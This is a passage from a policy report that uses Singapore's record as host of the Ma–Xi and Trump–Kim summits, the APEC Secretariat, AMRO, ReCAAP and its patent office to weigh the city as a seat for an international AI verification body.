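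Singapore had little to keep confidential as host. Two days after the meeting, amid accusations at home of backroom dealing, Taiwan's government published the text of what Ma had told Xi behind closed doors (Taipei Times, 2015). Taipei and Beijing had also each notified Washington on 2 November.

Ma said the meeting had set a model for future leaders (Office of the President, Taiwan, *Remarks by President Ma at international news conference*, 2015). He cited a Mainland Affairs Council poll in which 61.6 per cent of people in Taiwan supported the meeting and 26.1 per cent did not. The council had arranged the meeting, so its figures should be treated with some caution. Takeuchi reported that critics outnumbered supporters in Taiwanese polls.

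No sitting Taiwanese president has met Xi since the Singapore meeting. In January 2016 Taiwan elected Tsai Ing-wen, whose Democratic Progressive Party leans towards independence. She would not endorse the "1992 Consensus", which Ma and Xi had both affirmed in Singapore. It holds that there is one China but, in Taipei's reading, each side may say what that means. China then cut off contact between the two offices, including the hotline. Ma met Xi again in Beijing in April 2024, as a former president.

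The meeting therefore created a channel that depended entirely on who governed Taiwan, and Singapore could not have changed this. An AI agreement would need arrangements that stay in place after an election, which a venue alone cannot provide.

### Why both sides accepted Singapore

Commentators on both sides of the strait called Singapore neutral. Lu, in *Landmark talks in the Lion City*, a piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gave neutrality as a reason for choosing Singapore in 1993. Du, in *A trusted friend to both Beijing and Taipei*, added cultural affinity and the skill of Singapore's leaders. A commentary in the Malay Mail pointed out that meeting in Singapore also spared Taiwan any suspicion of siding with China's rivals in the South China Sea.

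Singapore's neutrality between China and Taiwan has always been conditional. It follows a one-China policy, and Beijing could rely on it not to treat Taiwan as a state. In May 2006 it did not let Chen Shui-bian, then Taiwan's president and a critic of Beijing, pass through. Taiwanese residents of Singapore who wanted to dine with him had to take a boat to an Indonesian island, according to Tumin (2015) in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*. The next year Singapore welcomed Ma, then a former mayor of Taipei. Singapore was friendly to Taiwan mainly when Taiwan's leaders were acceptable to Beijing, which helps explain why Beijing agreed to the venue.

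Taipei trusted Singapore for a different reason. Singapore is too small for large army exercises, so since 1975 it has sent troops to train in Taiwan under a programme known as Project Starlight. It kept the programme when it opened relations with China in 1990, and Beijing tolerated it. For Taiwan, which has few official partners, regular visits by a foreign army were a rare sign of commitment. Few other governments had both such a link and Beijing's confidence, though the link also gave China a way to put pressure on Singapore.

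### The Terrex seizure

On 23 November 2016, just over a year after the Ma–Xi meeting, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Terrex armoured troop carriers belonging to Singapore's army. A commercial APL container ship was carrying them home from an exercise in Taiwan and had stopped in Hong Kong. Customs said the shipment lacked the permits Hong Kong requires for military goods. The Hong Kong press reported that mainland officials had tipped off customs after the ship called at the Chinese port of Xiamen.

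China protested to Singapore within days. It objected to any military exchange with Taiwan by countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing, and told Singapore to respect the one-China principle. Singapore replied that the vehicles were state property and were protected by sovereign immunity, the rule that one state may not seize another's property. Lee wrote to Hong Kong's chief executive asking for their return. Hong Kong announced on 24 January 2017 that it would hand them back, and they reached Singapore on 30 January. A Hong Kong court later convicted APL and the ship's captain of breaking the permit rules.

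Because of those convictions, politics alone cannot explain the seizure. A customs service that finds undeclared armoured vehicles has reason to hold them. But Hong Kong kept another government's vehicles for two months, and Beijing used the time to complain about a programme it had tolerated for decades. Relations had also soured by then. Tsai had taken office in Taiwan, and Singapore had annoyed Beijing by speaking up for international law after a tribunal rejected much of China's claim to the South China Sea in July 2016.

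Hosting the Ma–Xi meeting evidently did not spare Singapore any of this. China had got what it wanted from the meeting and owed Singapore nothing further, and the Taiwanese government that had found Singapore a convenient go-between was out of office by late 2016. China might have pressed harder on a country it valued less, but this case cannot show that.

Singapore came out of the quarrel fairly well. It recovered the vehicles and did not publicly give up its training in Taiwan, though outsiders cannot know what the two governments said in private. The dispute did no lasting damage to relations with China. In May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Holds Talks with Singaporean Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan* (2026) described the two countries' partnership as having strong momentum.

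The seizure illustrates a practical problem for a body that would send inspectors and equipment abroad. Its headquarters agreement would bind the host state, but not the other states whose ports its equipment passed through. If an AI inspectorate in Singapore shipped a sealed server through Hong Kong on a commercial vessel, the server's immunity there would depend on whether China had agreed to respect it. Every member would have to agree in the treaty to respect such immunity, and the inspectorate would be wise to choose its shipping routes carefully.

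## The Trump–Kim summit of 2018

Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met on 12 June 2018 at the Capella Hotel on Sentosa, a resort island off Singapore's southern shore. They signed a short joint statement and flew home that night.

The United States and North Korea had no diplomatic relations, and the Korean War had ended in 1953 with an armistice instead of a peace treaty. In 2017 North Korea had tested its most powerful nuclear device and its first intercontinental missiles. Trump wanted Kim to give these weapons up, and outsiders would have needed inspections to confirm that he had. The summit is therefore a closer parallel than the Ma–Xi meeting to an AI agreement, in which rivals would also have to check on each other.

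### Why the two sides settled on Singapore

Trump liked the idea of meeting on the Korean border. Kim had met South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, there on 27 April, and three days later Trump asked on Twitter whether the border would be a more representative site than a third country. His officials reportedly preferred a neutral country such as Singapore, according to Chang (2018) in *The Straits Times*. Kim was said to prefer his capital, Pyongyang, but might have accepted the border or Mongolia. Switzerland, Indonesia and Thailand offered to host, and Stockholm was also a candidate, according to GBH's *Why Was Singapore Chosen to Host the Summit* (2018).

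*US Prefers Singapore as Venue for Trump-Kim Summit* (2018), a summary by the Singapore research school RSIS, cites a South Korean newspaper's source as saying that only Singapore and Mongolia were still possible venues by late April. Washington reportedly favoured Singapore because it could "best draw the attention of the entire world". Sweden and Switzerland had dropped out because a North Korean aircraft would have struggled to fly there non-stop.

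Singapore is a little over 3,000 miles from North Korea, within range of Kim's jet but far enough away to suit the Americans. Nah Liang Tuang, a Singapore researcher, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Singapore seen as natural choice for US-North Korea summit* that Trump might seem to be "giving way" if he travelled much further than Kim. That concern would have counted against both the Korean border and Mongolia.

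Kim flew to Singapore on a Boeing 747 lent by Air China, and that plane could also have reached Geneva. The range of his own jet, the reported reason for excluding Europe, was therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed. However, his officials may not have known in April that they could borrow the 747, or may not have wanted to depend on China.

North Korea's embassy in Singapore also explains less about the choice of host than many reports suggested. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, called the embassy one of North Korea's "key considerations" in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Media Doorstop* (2018). But North Korea also had embassies in Mongolia, Sweden and Switzerland. Having a North Korean embassy was probably a condition that every serious candidate met.

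Security did more to set Singapore apart. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought Singapore was probably the right choice because it had hosted major meetings without significant security or intelligence lapses. North Korea's advance team spent weeks inspecting the grounds and hotels. In the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Edited Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Interview* (2018), a BBC interviewer asked him whether Singapore's tight rules on protest had attracted Kim, and he replied that the issue was security, for Trump as much as for Kim.

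Singapore was closer to the United States than to North Korea. Wang Sheng, a Chinese specialist on Korea, suggested in the South China Morning Post's *Why Kim Jong-un may not want to meet Donald Trump in Singapore* that Washington might like the venue because Singapore had sided more with the Americans over North Korea. Singapore had also cut its trade with North Korea to almost nothing under UN sanctions.

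Balakrishnan said that the Americans approached Singapore first and the North Koreans later. In *CNN Interview with PM Lee Hsien Loong* (Prime Minister's Office, Singapore, 2018), Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong recalled that the two sides had sounded Singapore out, gone quiet for a while and then accepted. Singapore had not volunteered. The choice of Singapore is better evidence of trust than the Shangri-La Dialogue, because two hostile governments compared several places and agreed on one. But Singapore seems to have been Washington's preference and a compromise Kim could accept.

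### Five weeks of preparation

Trump announced the venue on 10 May, which gave Singapore less than five weeks to prepare. He cancelled the summit on 24 May and revived it a week later. Police planners had to work without a confirmed programme, and at one point North Korea's advance team abruptly cancelled its flight, as Shah, Singh and Hafidz (2018) recounted in the police magazine *Police Life*.

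Singapore first had to deal with UN sanctions, which banned some North Korean officials from travelling and froze their assets, so it could not simply admit whomever Kim brought. On 16 May it asked the Security Council's sanctions committee for a blanket waiver covering the summit and the planning meetings, according to The Star's *UN Security Council approves North Korea travel to Singapore* (2018). The committee's 15 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the request. Singapore submitted no names, and nobody objected before the deadline on 23 May, according to diplomats cited in Fox News' *UN exempts NKoreans meeting Trump from sanctions*.

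Singapore handled the sanctions exemption properly, but the request was easy to grant because every permanent member of the Security Council was willing to let the meeting happen. The committee gave Vietnam the same exemption for the next Trump–Kim summit, according to iNFOnews' *UN gives green light for North Koreans to travel to Vietnam*. A permanent institution could not rely on such waivers, because a single hostile state could block another member's delegates before any session. It would need a host with a standing duty to admit delegates, like the one the Netherlands accepted for the OPCW, and agreement on how that duty fits with UN sanctions.

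In the week before the summit, Balakrishnan met Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, and John Bolton, the national security adviser, in Washington on 5 June. On 7 and 8 June he was in Pyongyang, where he discussed logistics and security with the foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho. He then went to Beijing, according to SGGP's *Singaporean foreign minister arrives in Beijing after visit to Pyongyang* (2018). Balakrishnan said his officials' talks with the two advance teams were separate, and that Singapore had to be even-handed to be useful to either.

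The government secured the summit under the Public Order Act. As revised in 2017, the act let the home affairs minister declare a special event and give the police extra powers around it. Singapore had used the power only once before, for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders that April, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Singapore declares Shangri-La Hotel's vicinity as 'special event area'* (2018). The declaration for the Trump–Kim summit ran from 10 to 14 June. It mainly covered the city-centre hotel district where Trump and Kim stayed, and Sentosa with a kilometre of the surrounding sea, according to DW's *Singapore creates 'special zone' for Trump-Kim talks*.

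Inside these areas the police banned drones and a list of other items. In smaller special zones they could search people and vehicles, refuse them entry or remove them, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Declaration of the summit* (2018). In the same notice, the force reminded the public that any assembly needed a police permit. The port authority restricted shipping off Sentosa for 48 hours. Aviation authorities restricted the airspace for parts of 11, 12 and 13 June and required aircraft arriving at Changi Airport to slow down, Malay Mail reported.

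Singapore deployed more than 5,000 police for the summit, K. Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, said, according to Forces News. Jaipragas, in the *South China Morning Post*, gave a figure of about 5,000 for police officers and first responders together. *SAF successfully secures S'pore for Trump-Kim summit* (Teo, 2018) reports that the armed forces added 2,000 soldiers, with fighter jets, air-defence units and naval patrols, although they had the details only about a week beforehand. Gurkhas from a special police unit guarded Kim's hotel. When a leader asked to go sightseeing before the summit, the officers who guarded visiting leaders had three hours to plan the trip.

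In less visible work, the police and civil defence found Korean speakers in their own ranks and had court-certified interpreters test them. Police turned back an Australian former terror suspect at the border and arrested two South Korean journalists for trespassing at the North Korean ambassador's home. In Channel NewsAsia's *It's in Singapore's interest to help with peace process* (2018), Shanmugam cited both cases as proof of a "no-nonsense approach".

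Kim had not travelled so far since becoming leader, and he relied partly on Singapore's police to keep him alive. Neither Ma nor Xi had to trust Singapore that much when they met there. But Kim also brought his own guards, and the danger lasted three days. Singapore closed roads and slowed its airport for the summit, which it could not do all year to protect a permanent institution.

### What it cost and who paid

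On 10 June Lee estimated the summit's cost at about S$20 million, with security making up perhaps half (Singapore Prime Minister's Office, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at Doorstop Interview with Local Media*, 2018). The government ended up spending about S$16.3 million, then worth some US$12 million, and security was the largest part (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *MFA Spokesperson's Comments in Response to Media Queries*, 2018).

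The total covers only what Singapore spent, and the ministry did not publish a detailed breakdown. Lee's estimate included security and communications, among them a media centre in the Formula One pit building for the 2,500 registered journalists. It also included Kim's hotel bill. Balakrishnan confirmed that Singapore was paying the bill and called it hospitality he would have offered anyway.

The cost of the summit annoyed some Singaporeans on social media. The Irrawaddy reported one commentator's reply that it came to the price of a plate of chicken rice for each citizen. Shanmugam argued that Singapore was seven hours from the Korean Peninsula by air but only 20 minutes by missile, and that a conflict there would hurt jobs, trade and investment. Lee would not promise any specific return, but he expected a gain in reputation, which he said he could not quantify.

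### The joint statement

In the White House's four-point *Joint Statement* (2018), Trump promised security guarantees to North Korea, and Kim reaffirmed his commitment to denuclearisation.

1. The two countries will establish new relations, in line with their peoples' desire for peace and prosperity.
2. They will join efforts to build a lasting peace regime on the Korean Peninsula.
3. North Korea, reaffirming a declaration that Kim and Moon had signed in April, commits to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula".
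4. They will recover the remains of prisoners of war and missing soldiers, and immediately repatriate those already identified.

The third point was the reason for the summit, and it lacked the four things that would have let anyone check it.

| Missing element | What it would have settled | What the statement contained |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which weapons, materials, factories and missiles had to go, and whether American forces were part of the bargain | The phrase "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", without explanation |
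| Declaration | What North Korea possessed, and where | Nothing |
| Timetable | Who would act first, and by when | A promise to act "fully and expeditiously" |
| Verification | Who would inspect, with what access, and how the parties would deal with a breach | Nothing |

Inspectors cannot start without a state's declaration, because they check it against what they find on the ground. A state cannot draw up a complete declaration until the parties agree what it must include. Without a deadline, a state that has done nothing can still claim to be working towards its goal. Kim could therefore have built new enrichment plants the week after the summit without clearly breaking the third point.

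The summit statement did not define denuclearisation, which concealed a disagreement. For Washington, the term meant that North Korea would give up its weapons. North Korea read "Korean Peninsula" more broadly, and its state media said in December 2018 that the phrase also meant removing the American nuclear threat to the North. Balakrishnan, who had met both leaders, said the day before the summit that the question of definition was "clearly" in the air. Lee had also spoken of "Complete Verifiable Irreversible Denuclearisation", the Security Council's formula. The statement kept "complete" but omitted "verifiable" and "irreversible".

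The promise to return remains was the most specific and had the quickest result: North Korea handed over 55 boxes in July 2018. Trump announced at his press conference that he would suspend military exercises with South Korea, a concession that is not in the joint statement.

A first meeting between leaders can reasonably leave the details to officials. Balakrishnan called the summit "necessary but not sufficient", and Trump and Kim agreed that Pompeo would lead further negotiations "at the earliest possible date". The fault lay in the talks that followed. By late August they were continuing without progress on denuclearisation, according to CNN's *A Look Back at the Trump-Kim Summit* (2018).

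### From Hanoi to the present

Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 and left without an agreement. Trump said Kim had wanted all sanctions lifted in return for closing only part of his nuclear programme. Ri, the North Korean foreign minister, said North Korea had asked for partial relief and offered to dismantle the nuclear material plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, with American experts present. The Americans wanted other sites included, among them an enrichment plant that North Korea had not acknowledged.

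On either account, the two sides were stuck on which facilities counted and what each step was worth, questions that the Singapore statement had left open. A declaration would have brought the hidden plant into the talks at the start, though North Korea might well have refused to make one.

The two leaders met a third time in June 2019, at the Korean border. Their negotiators met in Stockholm that October, but the talks ended within a day. None of these meetings produced a verified limit on North Korea's programme.

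The programme has grown since. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a further extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon had been under construction since mid-September and was externally complete by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was operating four enrichment facilities every day. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

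Trump said that month that he was eager to meet Kim during a trip to China, but North Korea had not replied when *The Straits Times* reported Grossi's findings. Kim's terms have hardened since 2018, when he signed a promise to work towards giving up North Korea's nuclear status. In February 2026 he said that the two countries could "get along well" if Washington accepted that status, according to Asia News Network's *Singapore encourages North Korea to keep dialogue channels open amid global uncertainty*.

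Singapore has kept its access to Pyongyang. Balakrishnan returned in May 2026 at North Korea's invitation, and he and the head of the North Korean legislature recalled Kim's 2018 visit to Singapore, according to *Working Visit of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to Pyongyang* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He urged North Korea to keep communication channels open. Few governments friendly to Washington could have delivered that message in person, but no one has reported that it changed North Korea's policy.

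### Did the venue succeed and the parties fail?

Singapore's defenders can fairly argue that it hosted the summit well and that Trump and Kim were responsible for the poor results. The same two governments later met in Hanoi, at the Korean border and in Stockholm, two of which had been on the original list of candidates, and did no better. If the choice of Singapore had caused the poor results, moving the talks should have helped somewhat.

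The day before the summit, Lee called Singapore "the tea and coffee pourers", with no influence on the discussion or the outcome. Singapore is therefore not to blame for the result, but the summit is also poor evidence that it could help parties keep a verified agreement, because nobody asked it to hold declarations, guard samples or judge claims of cheating.

Even a successful summit in June 2018 could have left Singapore with no part in verification. If Kim had agreed to inspections, the inspectors would probably have come from the IAEA in Vienna, perhaps with American experts. They would have worked in North Korea and sent their samples to laboratories outside Singapore.

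Some of the qualities that won Singapore the summit may have made a thin agreement more likely. Washington reportedly wanted a place that would draw the world's attention, and Singapore hosted thousands of journalists. Lee said officials were still negotiating the text on 11 June, so the leaders had to sign whatever was ready or leave without an agreement in front of the press. He warned that day against seeking a "photo opportunity" and declaring victory on "an empty document". Trump and Kim were still mostly responsible, since they chose the date and the publicity as well as the city.

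The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, took diplomats and technical experts about two years to negotiate, mainly in Geneva, Lausanne and Vienna. Its text and annexes ran to more than 150 pages of limits, dates and inspection rules. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but their verification did not prevent Trump from withdrawing in May 2018, five weeks before he met Kim. Lee pointed out that the deal was "not quite a treaty", so an American president could undo it without Congress.

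The comparison suggests that, for talks on AI, Singapore's record with leaders may matter less than its ability to host experts. Trump and Kim needed a third country because neither could easily have gone to the other's capital. American and Chinese leaders can visit each other, as Trump's trip to see Xi in May 2026 showed. But their technical teams would have to spend months agreeing what counts as a powerful model and which data centres each side must declare, and they might well prefer to do so in a neutral city with good flights and few reporters.

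## The APEC Secretariat and treaty bodies that collect members' data

Singapore has hosted the APEC Secretariat since 1993. APEC's members include the United States, China and Taiwan, but the Secretariat does not check whether they keep their promises. Three other bodies in Singapore come closer to verification: a research office that examines its members' economies, a centre that collects governments' reports of piracy, and the national patent office, which judges inventions under an international treaty.

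### A seat for APEC

APEC began in 1989, when ministers from 12 economies met in Canberra, and at first it had no staff of its own. By their third meeting, in Seoul in 1991, the ministers had found a way to admit China, Hong Kong and Taiwan together, according to *Launching APEC 1989* (2023), a report by ICAS, a think tank that studies US-China relations. Taiwan joined as Chinese Taipei. APEC calls its members "economies", officially because it deals with trade, but the word also avoids the question of which members are states.

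In September 1992 ministers from 15 economies, including the three newcomers, met in Bangkok and founded the Secretariat. Their declaration (APEC, 1992) described it as a "support mechanism" based in Singapore and directed by the members' senior officials. APEC's *Fourth Ministerial Meeting Joint Statement* (1992) records the choice of Singapore in one sentence and gives no reason for it.

Singapore was a founding member of APEC and had hosted its second ministerial meeting in 1990. Several Southeast Asian governments feared that a forum containing the United States and Japan would overshadow ASEAN, so putting the Secretariat in an ASEAN country probably reassured them. China, Taiwan and the United States all accepted Singapore, although China had been a member for less than a year. They had little to lose, because the ministers were setting up a small administrative office and capped APEC's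 1993 budget at US$2 million.

Singapore first gave the Secretariat temporary offices at Alexandra Point, a tower overlooking the port. It then built a headquarters at Heng Mui Keng Terrace, next to the National University of Singapore. The prime ministers of Singapore and Thailand opened the building in September 2003, according to *Opening of APEC Secretariat Building* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2003). Singapore therefore waited a decade to provide a permanent headquarters, by which time the Secretariat's future was fairly safe.

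### Seconded staff and small budgets

The first executive director was an American diplomat who served for a year. The post now has a fixed three-year term, according to *APEC Secretariat*, by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry. Members' governments lend most of the officials who run the programmes.

An unclassified American embassy cable, published as Scoop's *APEC Secretariat Staffing, Employment, and Budget Data* (2008), lists 24 officials from 17 economies working in the Secretariat, including one each from China, the United States and Chinese Taipei. Singapore had four, the most of any economy. The officials' own governments paid their salaries and housing. Another 29 posts went to local hires, most of them Singaporeans. The Secretariat has since grown to about 60 people, of whom about 17 are seconded, according to APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In August 2026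 APEC's published staff list also included a representative of that year's host economy, China, which holds the leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November.

Secondment is cheap and keeps members interested in the work. It would be a poor way to staff a verification body, because officials whose home government pays their salary and decides their next promotion have strong reason to be cautious when reporting on it. This hardly matters in APEC, where the officials mostly organise working groups on subjects such as customs, energy and tourism.

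From 1999, APEC members' regular contributions were about US$3.38 million a year for at least a decade. In 2007 four members gave another US$6.5 million, nearly twice that amount, for particular projects. More than half came from Australia, and US$700,000 came from China. Gifts this large let a few donors shape what an organisation does. That is tolerable when the money buys training courses, but members of an AI verification body would object if the largest donor could in effect choose which inspections to pay for.

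### Why the Secretariat has nothing to verify

APEC works by consensus, and its members take on commitments voluntarily. No treaty binds them to those commitments, so the Secretariat has no legal standard for judging members and no power to demand information from them. When a member falls short of a goal, the only response is further discussion.

The APEC Secretariat has little power to resolve disputes between members. At the 2018 summit in Papua New Guinea, leaders failed for the first time to agree on a declaration, because the United States and China could not settle its wording on trade. The Secretariat had no authority to propose a settlement, and APEC's working groups carried on as before. Governments rarely have reason to attack such a weak office, which helps explain why it has stayed in Singapore for more than thirty years without a serious dispute over its location.

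The arrangement for Taiwan is more useful as a precedent. Taiwanese and Chinese officials have worked in the same small office, in a country that recognises only Beijing. APEC's standard *Contract* (2014) requires even the Secretariat's suppliers to follow its rules on names. There would be a practical reason to include Taiwan in an agreement to monitor AI chips, because its factories make most of the advanced ones, and few international bodies offer a working model for including it. Beijing might still refuse, because membership of a body with treaty powers would look much more like statehood than the membership it accepted in APEC, a trade forum without binding rules.

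### Immunity under Singapore law

Singapore protects the Secretariat through an order under its 1948 Act on international organisations. As worded, the Act covers any organisation to which Singapore and at least one foreign sovereign power belong. It does not require every member to be a state, so Singapore can protect an office where Taiwanese officials work without taking a position on Taiwan's status.

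The Act, as reproduced on Singapore Statutes Online, protects some of an organisation's people more than others, and the order for each body sets how much protection it gets. Members' representatives, high officials and people on missions can have the same immunity from legal process as a foreign envoy, and their homes can be inviolable. Other employees are immune only for their official acts. The government must publish in its official gazette the names of everyone with an envoy's immunity. These would probably include inspectors, who would count as people on missions, and a verification body might not want foreign intelligence services to have a list of their names.

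One Act does not cover everything that organisations ask for. In 2016 Singapore made two orders for the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which examines members' economies. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office) Order 2016* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2016) grants the basic immunities. The second order (Singapore Statutes Online, 2016) adds protection for all documents that AMRO holds and freedom from censorship. In 2025 Singapore again used several instruments for a regional centre of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. They include the *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (IEA Regional Cooperation Centre) Order 2025* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2025). The *Immigration (Exemption from Singapore Visa — IEA Regional Cooperation Centre) Order 2025* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2025)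 exempts the heads of the IEA and its parent organisation from Singapore's visa requirement.

Singapore can make these orders without a long passage through parliament because they are not new Acts, but they still take time. The World Meteorological Organization signed an agreement on its Singapore office in August 2017. The order giving it effect, the *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (World Meteorological Organization) Order 2018* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2018), did not begin until September 2018. An AI body should not move files or equipment to Singapore before its own order is in force.

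An organisation's immunity also does not extend to its suppliers. The APEC Secretariat's standard contract is governed by Singapore law and subject to the jurisdiction of Singapore's courts. It requires contractors to keep information secret unless a competent court orders them to disclose it. These terms are sensible for a forum that buys workshop reports. If a verification body rented computers from a commercial cloud company on the same terms, a court could order the company to hand over data that would be protected in the body's own archives.

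### Three bodies that receive information

AMRO, the piracy centre and the patent office all receive information that somebody might prefer to keep private, and they treat it quite differently.

| | AMRO | Piracy centre (ReCAAP) | Singapore's patent office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses what | Governments disclose economic and financial data | Governments report attacks and imminent threats | Inventors describe their inventions |
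| Who judges it | AMRO's economists | The centre's staff | Singapore's patent examiners |
| What becomes public | Reports, under a policy that members set | Statistics and reports, with the source government's consent | The application and the search report, usually after 18 months |
| What an objector can do | Appeal to a committee of members | Withhold consent, or negotiate | Reply, amend or withdraw |

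### AMRO and its members' economies

AMRO grew out of the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when several governments ran short of dollars. The ASEAN states, China, Japan and South Korea later agreed to lend one another dollars in an emergency, in exchange for the borrower's own currency. AMRO (2024) puts the size of this arrangement at US$240 billion. Governments that might have to lend wanted someone to watch the borrowers' economies, and AMRO does this.

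AMRO started in April 2011 as a Singapore company limited by guarantee, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysia signs AMRO agreement* (2015). Its members signed a treaty in October 2014 to turn it into an international organisation. The treaty took effect on 9 February 2016, after China ratified it the previous September, as ASEAN (2014) records, and Singapore's immunities order began the same day. Starting as a company let AMRO work for almost five years before the treaty took effect. An AI secretariat could start the same way, though members would be rash to send it secrets until it had stronger protection than an ordinary company.

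AMRO's treaty requires each member to provide the information that AMRO reasonably needs, but only as far as the member's own laws permit. No member has to give details that would disclose the affairs of individuals or companies. These limits would defeat most AI verification. AMRO can assess a country's debts from national totals, but an inspector checking whether somebody had trained a forbidden model would need to know what a particular company did in a particular data centre. A member could also pass a secrecy law and cite it to withhold the data.

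AMRO's staff may visit each member once a year for consultations on its economy, but the treaty gives them no right to enter offices or take documents. They must write their reports independently, and the members promise not to try to influence the staff. Unlike APEC's seconded officials, they owe their duty to AMRO alone.

The members nevertheless control the organisation through an Executive Committee of finance and central bank officials. The committee reviews the reports, sets the publication policy and can suspend the director. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the voting power. In the swap arrangement, China and Hong Kong together have about 28 per cent of the votes, as does Japan. If AMRO's shares are the same, neither China nor Japan could block a decision alone, but either could with a few allies.

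AMRO can send its views to a government informally and in confidence, but it also publishes some of its work, including the Annual Consultation Reports listed in its *ASEAN+3 Finance Process*. The treaty gives no member an explicit veto over a report about itself. It leaves the rules on publication to the committee, so the strength of an objection depends on a policy the members can change. Disputes over the treaty's meaning go to negotiation for up to six months and then to the same committee, whose decision is final. The OPCW's agreement with the Netherlands sends disputes to outside arbitrators instead.

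In 2011 China and Japan each wanted their own national to be AMRO's first director, so they split the three-year term. Wei Benhua of China served the first year and Yoichi Nemoto of Japan served the other two. China does not appear to have publicly refused to give AMRO data or blocked one of its reports, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour, since the treaty would keep most such disputes confidential.

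Since 2021 a member has been able to draw 40 per cent of its share of the swap arrangement without an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, but it needs one to draw the rest. So although China, Japan and their neighbours have set up their own monitor in Singapore and pay most of its costs, they still rely largely on the IMF's judgement when large sums are at stake. This may be partly because the IMF can impose conditions that neighbours would find awkward to impose on each other.

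As host state, Singapore pays AMRO's office expenses, and all members share the remaining costs, including salaries. AMRO's legal protection is strongest in Singapore. Other members may limit its immunities to what their own laws allow, except for protections that the committee considers fundamentally necessary, so notes that an economist takes in another member's capital could be better protected once they are in Singapore.

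### ReCAAP and reports of piracy

The Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships in Asia (ReCAAP) grew out of a Japanese proposal. Governments concluded it in 2004, and its Information Sharing Centre opened in Singapore in November 2006. China joined at the start, and the United States joined in 2014.

Each government names a focal point, usually its coast guard or a maritime agency. When the government learns of an attack or an imminent threat, it must promptly tell the centre through that office. The centre's staff classify each incident by severity, warn other members, and compile statistics for governments and shipping companies. They do not rule on whether the coastal state did enough to prevent the incident.

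The centre must keep a member's information confidential unless that member has agreed in advance to its release. A government embarrassed by robberies in its ports can therefore limit what others read about them, and it can also report them late. Members must negotiate any disputes over the agreement, with no tribunal to make a final decision.

Shipping companies can also get figures on attacks from the International Maritime Bureau, a business organisation whose centre in Kuala Lumpur takes reports directly from ships' captains. Outsiders can compare the two sets of figures, which makes it harder for a government to hide an attack. An AI agreement would benefit from something similar, such as a way for a company's employees to report a suspected breach without going through their government.

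The most serious resistance came from Singapore's neighbours. Malaysia and Indonesia took part in the negotiations but did not join. Both were worried about their sovereignty over the Strait of Malacca, which they share with Singapore, and both had reportedly wanted to host the centre themselves. They have cooperated with it informally, but the centre has had to work without them as full members, although their waters matter most to its work. Choosing Singapore as a seat can therefore create political problems in the region. These would probably be smaller for an AI agreement, unless the data centres that Malaysia has been building near the Singapore border became important enough to need inspection.

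China, by contrast, had little reason to object, because the agreement leaves territorial claims untouched and gives no member the right to enforce the law in another's territory. China could share reports of robberies with rival claimants in the South China Sea without conceding anything to them. The United States could join on the same terms.

### Judging inventions for other countries

An inventor who wants patents in many countries can file one application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in Geneva administers. One of a small group of patent offices then searches earlier patents and publications and gives an opinion on whether the invention is new, inventive and useful to industry. Singapore's office has done this work since September 2015 and was the first in Southeast Asia to do it.

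The opinion is not binding, and each country's patent office still decides whether to grant a patent. An inventor who disagrees with the opinion can amend the claims or ask for a further examination. WIPO publishes the application 18 months after the inventor first filed, unless the inventor withdraws it in time to keep it secret.

This is the closest of the three to AI testing in that Singapore's examiners see valuable private information before the public does and apply a set procedure to it. Foreign applicants can often choose which office does the search, and American ones can choose Singapore's. In 2020 the Chinese and Singapore offices began a pilot scheme that let Chinese applicants choose it too, if they filed in English.

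But governments first decide what can leave the country. China and the United States both require a security check before an inventor files abroad, and the treaty lets any member withhold an application on national security grounds, so the examiners see only what governments release. A state could withhold its most powerful AI models in the same way, and a testing laboratory in Singapore would then receive only the harmless ones.

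The patent office is also an agency of Singapore's government, without the immunities of an international body. Applicants rely on the treaty's confidentiality rules and on Singapore's laws. Companies have evidently found these protections good enough for unpublished inventions. Governments might not find them good enough for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI model, because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole system.

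In March 2020 Daren Tang, the chief executive of Singapore's patent office, ran against Wang Binying, a Chinese official, to lead WIPO. Washington had campaigned hard against her, and Tang won the decisive vote by 55 to 28. The Chinese pilot scheme with his old office began six months later, so Beijing does not seem to have held the defeat against the office.

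## The INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation

The INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation is the closest thing Singapore has to a shared technical laboratory. Police officers and civilian analysts from dozens of countries work there on malicious software, seized devices and online fraud.

INTERPOL links the police forces of 196 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Its officers cannot make arrests. Each member runs a national bureau that exchanges messages with the others, and INTERPOL keeps shared databases of wanted people, fingerprints and stolen passports. Its headquarters have been in Lyon, France, since 1989.

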